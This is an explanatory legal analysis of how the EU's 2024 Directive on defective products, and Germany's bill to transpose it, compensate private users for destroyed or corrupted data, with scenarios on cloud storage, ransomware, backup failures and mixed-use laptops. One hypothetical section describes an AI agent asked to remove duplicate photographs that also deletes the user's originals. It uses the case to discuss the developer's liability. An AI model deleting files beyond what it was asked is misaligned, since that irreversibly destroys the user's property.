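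The Commission had already identified damage to a user's digital property as a new kind of harm in its 2018 evaluation of the 1985 Directive, a year before the expert group published its report. The impact assessment also relied on BEUC, Insurance Europe (the insurers' association) and the Bulgarian case. The evidence suggests that the expert group had limited influence, supplying legal analysis for a change that the Commission had other reasons to consider.

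The rule also differs from Key Finding 32, which bases liability on contract, property, breach of a rule or intent. Under the Commission's proposal and the 2024 Directive, the victim needs none of these grounds if a defective product destroyed her private data. For example, a customer whose private data is lost when faulty software wipes a cloud server can claim against the software's manufacturer, even though she does not own the server and has no contract with the manufacturer. The rule does not cover her loss if a careless contractor knocks the server over, so she would have to rely on the expert group's four grounds and on national law.

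The report and the Commission's proposal are most alike in how they treat a product that breaks a safety rule. Under the report's Key Finding 24, such a breach could reverse the burden of proof. Under the proposal, a court would presume a product defective if it breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the damage in question. This similarity makes some influence plausible, but it concerns proof in product liability generally and does not show that the data clause came from the report.

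## How the 2024 Directive compensates lost data

Article 6(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists three types of damage: death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Because data loss is listed separately, in point (c), claimants no longer have to link the loss to a damaged object.

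Under the Directive, manufacturers do not have to pay for damage to the defective product itself, but this exception applies only to property, not to data. If a defective external drive fails and destroys the photographs on it, the owner can claim data recovery costs from the manufacturer, but she still has to turn to the seller for the price of the drive.

### Data, destruction and corruption

The Directive takes its definition of data from the Data Governance Act, a 2022 EU regulation on data sharing. The definition covers any digital representation of acts, facts or information, and any compilation of these, including sound and video recordings. Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an opinion for the German parliament's legal affairs committee, notes that this includes machine data as well as personal data. Schmidt-Kessel (2026), in *Stellungnahme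 zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an opinion for the same committee, also counts copies of media content and software as data.

A June 2026 draft of the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a proposal to simplify EU digital law, would repeal the Data Governance Act, which contains the definition of data that the 2024 Directive borrows. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill to transpose the Directive, avoids this problem by referring to the definition as it stood on 30 May 2022.

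The Directive does not define destruction or corruption. Recital 20 gives the example of files deleted from a hard drive. Schmidt-Kessel argues that the clause protects existing data against damage but does not cover products that create faulty data. On this view, a fitness watch corrupts data if it garbles last year's records, but not if it records the wrong heart rate.

### Mixed use

If someone uses a laptop and the files on it for both home and work, the Directive covers damage to the laptop but not the destruction or corruption of the files. It excludes property only if the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes. The data clause lacks the word "exclusively", and under recital 22 any professional use of the data rules out compensation. The German government reads the clause the same way.

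Schmidt-Kessel argues that data stay protected if their professional use is only subordinate, because the legislators drew the line at exclusive professional use only for property. He acknowledges that Wagner took a different view in a 2025 paper. Schmidt-Kessel's reading is hard to reconcile with recital 22. Recitals do not bind courts as articles do, but this one fits the wording of the provision. A court might still ignore a trivial connection with work, for example if someone once showed a holiday photograph in a presentation.

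The legislators wanted to limit litigation, but excluding data used for work creates new disputes. The claimant has to prove the damage, which probably includes proving that she did not use the files for work. Under Article 9, a manufacturer that shows a need for evidence can ask the court to make her disclose it, so she may have to reveal what else was on her disk. The Directive also leaves open whether courts should assess use file by file. They probably should, since otherwise one invoice could bar compensation for thousands of family photographs in the same folder.

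Schmidt-Kessel suggests a more precise limit. If a court accepts that some mixed-use data are protected, it could compensate private losses but not business losses such as lost revenue. This would address the fear of very large claims while still compensating private users, although the Directive's text offers little support for this approach.

The exclusion of data used professionally also covers data used in work for an employer. German consumer law has treated employees more generously since 2002, and Schmidt-Kessel wants the German statute to exclude only data used for self-employed work. A teacher who prepares lessons on her own computer could then claim for lost lesson plans.

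### Software as a product

The Directive compensates only damage suffered by natural persons, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. As under the 1985 Directive, the claimant must prove damage, defect and causation, but not fault.

Software, including AI systems, is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. An app that costs nothing can still be commercial, for example if users provide personal data in exchange for it and the supplier uses that data for advertising.

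Scholars disagree about whether the new liability covers cloud storage. Schmidt-Kessel considers cloud storage a leading example, because the software has to keep customers' files intact. He reports that Wagner's 2025 article seems to take the opposite view on the basis of recital 17, under which the Directive does not apply to services as such. Schmidt-Kessel replies that the recital excludes internet access services and does not mention cloud storage.

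A customer who loses files stored in the cloud has the better argument against the provider if the provider's software failed, because software is still a product when people use it through the cloud. The Directive also treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so a provider could be liable for in-house software that deletes customers' files by mistake. But if a technician wipes the wrong server by hand, no product has failed, and the customer has to rely on the contract with the provider.

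### Defects and proof

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Poor performance alone does not make it defective. A photo editor may be defective if it overwrites original files without warning, but not just because its filters are ugly. Courts also consider how the product interacts with other products and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements.

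A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect in three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

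Wagner points out a contradiction in the second presumption. Under Article 7, a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective, but under Article 10 a breach of a safety rule only creates a presumption of defectiveness, which the manufacturer can rebut. He expects the Court of Justice to resolve the contradiction. Until then, a manufacturer that left out a mandatory security feature can still argue that its product was not defective.

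If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes causation. In technically complex cases, a claimant who still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. According to recital 48, she does not have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule.

None of these presumptions helps her prove that the files existed. The Bulgarian claimant who could not show what his drive had contained would face the same difficulty today. The German federal government also limits the presumption of causation to the link between the defect and the deletion. The claimant must prove the resulting financial loss under the ordinary rules, which allow German courts to estimate it.

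Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law may exclude or limit a claim under the Directive, so a manufacturer cannot avoid such a claim through a software licence that rejects all responsibility for lost data. The claimant must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company, and her claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

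### Which losses count

The Directive covers all material losses that result from the damage, including the cost of recovering or restoring data. As in Parliament's draft, a victim who can get the files back for free may have no loss to claim. The same applies if the company restores them for her.

Member States decide how to calculate compensation. Under the German bill, the victim can demand the money needed to restore the data instead of letting the manufacturer restore it. The German government explains that she can claim the cost of downloading music again even if she never downloads it. If restoration is impossible or disproportionately expensive, she receives compensation only if the data had an economic value.

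Someone who loses family photographs can claim a specialist's fee if the files are recoverable. If nobody can recover them, she will usually receive nothing, even though her loss is greater.

Compensation for distress could fill this gap, but the Directive leaves non-material losses to national law, and the German bill does not cover them when data are lost. Wagner approves, because German law also does not compensate owners for the sentimental value of damaged objects. This treats data and objects consistently, but the rule suits replaceable objects better than photographs. Wagner expects most claims for private data to be small, such as the price of buying an e-book again.

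Some claims will be larger. Schmidt-Kessel argues that victims must also be able to recover economic losses from being unable to use the data. For example, if a defective program deletes the only key to a private cryptocurrency wallet, the owner could try to claim the value of the coins. The phrase "all material losses" supports such a claim, and the Directive sets no upper limit on compensation.

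### Lost data and leaked data

Recital 20 distinguishes destroyed or corrupted data from data leaks, because copying someone's files without permission does not destroy them. Recital 24 adds that a privacy infringement alone does not trigger liability under the Directive. Victims of a leak have to use other laws, above all Article 82 of the GDPR.

If a hacker copies a user's private photographs and then deletes them, the user may have a product liability claim for the deletion and a GDPR claim for the leak. The Bundesregierung notes that the two claims can also overlap, because unlawful processing may itself destroy data. Unlike a GDPR claim, a product liability claim is against the manufacturer and also covers non-personal data. Article 82 of the GDPR expressly covers non-material damage, so a German user may be able to claim for distress under the GDPR when she cannot under product liability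 law.

### An AI agent deletes a user's files

Suppose someone asks an AI agent on her home computer to remove duplicate photographs, and it deletes the originals as well. The agent is a product, and its developer is liable if it was defective. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour (recital 32). A warning about possible mistakes does not make an otherwise defective product safe (recital 31).

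The court would still have to decide how much safety the public may expect from software that has permission to delete files. The lack of a confirmation step or an undo function would support a finding that the agent was defective. If the user saw a list of the files and approved the deletion, the developer could deny that the agent was defective or argue that her own fault should reduce the compensation. If one company sold the agent and another supplied a defective model for it, she could claim the full amount from either.

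The developer might try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years where a manufacturer succeeded with this defence under the German statute. The defence looks particularly weak here because developers already know that agents misread instructions.

Information is not a product under recital 13, and Wagner concludes that product liability does not cover a chatbot's false medical advice, even if someone falls ill after following it. By the same reasoning, a user who wipes her disk by typing a command that a chatbot suggested probably has no claim under the Directive, though she may have one if an AI agent runs the command.

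### Ransomware encrypts the files

If criminals install ransomware through a vulnerability that made a product defective, the manufacturer is liable for the whole loss, because under Article 13 a third party's act does not reduce its liability. A manufacturer that could have supplied the necessary security update cannot avoid liability by showing that the vulnerability arose after the sale. But if it supplied the update and the user negligently failed to install it, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. A user who gave her password to a fraudster has no claim unless a defective product contributed to the damage.

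It is less certain that encryption counts as corruption. The files still exist and the right key would restore them, but the attack has altered them and made them useless to their owner. Recital 20 also mentions "temporarily unavailable data" as a case where there may be no material loss, which suggests that unavailability can count as damage. The better view is therefore that the clause covers encryption. It is more doubtful that the victim can recover a ransom payment. The payment is arguably a cost of restoring the data, but a court might regard it as the victim's own choice.

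### A backup program fails

A backup program that overwrites the only good copy of a file has clearly destroyed data. The case is harder if the program silently stops saving copies and the user finds out only when her hard disk wears out, because the disk failure destroyed the files and the program just failed to prevent the loss.

Article 7 requires courts to consider whether a product intended to prevent damage failed to do so. Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm, which can be defective although it does not start the fire. By analogy, the backup company should be liable for files that a working program would have saved. The company could reply, using Schmidt-Kessel's distinction, that failing to create a copy is not the same as damaging existing data. This reply should fail once the originals are gone, because the program's purpose was to protect them. If the originals survive,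 the user has lost nothing except perhaps the price of the program, and any claim for that would fall under her contract.

### A mixed-use laptop burns with its files

A defective charger sets fire to a laptop that its owner bought separately and used for both private and professional purposes. She can claim for the laptop because the Directive covers mixed-use property. The files on it were also mixed-use, but the data clause does not cover mixed-use data.

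A claimant whose laptop was damaged could argue that the cost of restoring her files results from that damage, as German lawyers did when they treated lost data as damage to the storage medium. Article 6(2) covers "all material losses" resulting from property damage and makes no exception for data. The concern about too many lawsuits is also less relevant here, because she can sue over the laptop anyway.

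The manufacturer would reply that the specific rule on data takes precedence. Recital 22 rules out compensation under the Directive for the loss of mixed-use data, without distinguishing between files lost in a fire and files lost through a software error. If the owner's argument succeeded, her claim would again depend on whether the hardware was damaged, which the separate data clause was meant to make irrelevant. The manufacturer's position therefore seems slightly stronger, but the text does not settle the question.

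### What remains for businesses

Companies cannot claim under the Directive, and self-employed people cannot claim under it for their work data. Article 2(4) preserves their contractual claims and any other national claims that do not depend on a product being defective as the Directive defines it. Article 6(3) likewise leaves compensation under other liability regimes to national law.

In Germany, a business without a useful contract must therefore rely on fault liability under § 823(1) of the Civil Code, where the long-running dispute over whether data are a protected interest continues. Wagner supports recognising them as one and observes that the Directive is the first product liability law to protect data expressly in the same way as property. This may encourage German courts to do the same but does not oblige them to. A business also gets less help with evidence, because the new disclosure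 rules apply only to product liability claims.

Wagner nevertheless opposes extending the data clause to business data, because manufacturers would face very large and unpredictable claims whenever malware exploited their products. He is more critical of the exclusion of business property. He calls it absurd that, when a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a private car can use product liability law but the owner of a delivery van cannot.

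It is also unclear whether a Member State could extend the clause. Article 3 prohibits national rules that diverge from the Directive. Schmidt-Kessel thinks this leaves states free to cover further types of damage, and cites *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), in which the Court of Justice allowed such an extension for business property under the 1985 Directive. Wagner doubts it, because in an earlier case against France the Court held that states may depart from the 1985 Directive only where that Directive authorises them to. The 2009 judgment makes Schmidt-Kessel's view plausible, but the Court has not yet applied that judgment to the 2024 Directive.

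### Transposition in Germany

Member States have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the Directive. A directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another, so if a state misses the deadline, a user who loses files cannot sue the manufacturer there on the basis of Article 6 alone. She can still ask the courts to interpret existing law in line with the Directive.

The German government sent its bill to parliament on 25 February 2026. The Bundestag held the first reading on 4 March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), and its legal affairs committee heard experts on 13 April. The bill follows the Directive closely on data and does not extend protection to business or mixed-use files.

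The Bundesregierung's bill also closes a small gap between the two Directives. The 2024 Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 Directive continues to apply to those placed on the market before that date, so neither clearly covers a product launched on the day itself. The bill applies the old German statute to products launched up to and including 8 December and the new one to those launched from 9 December.

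Much of the software people use will predate the deadline. If a company substantially modifies it through an update after that date, recital 40 treats the modified version as newly made available, which should bring it under the new rules. An ordinary bug fix does not have this effect. A user who loses her photographs in 2027 may therefore have to show when the program that deleted them reached the market and how much it has changed since.
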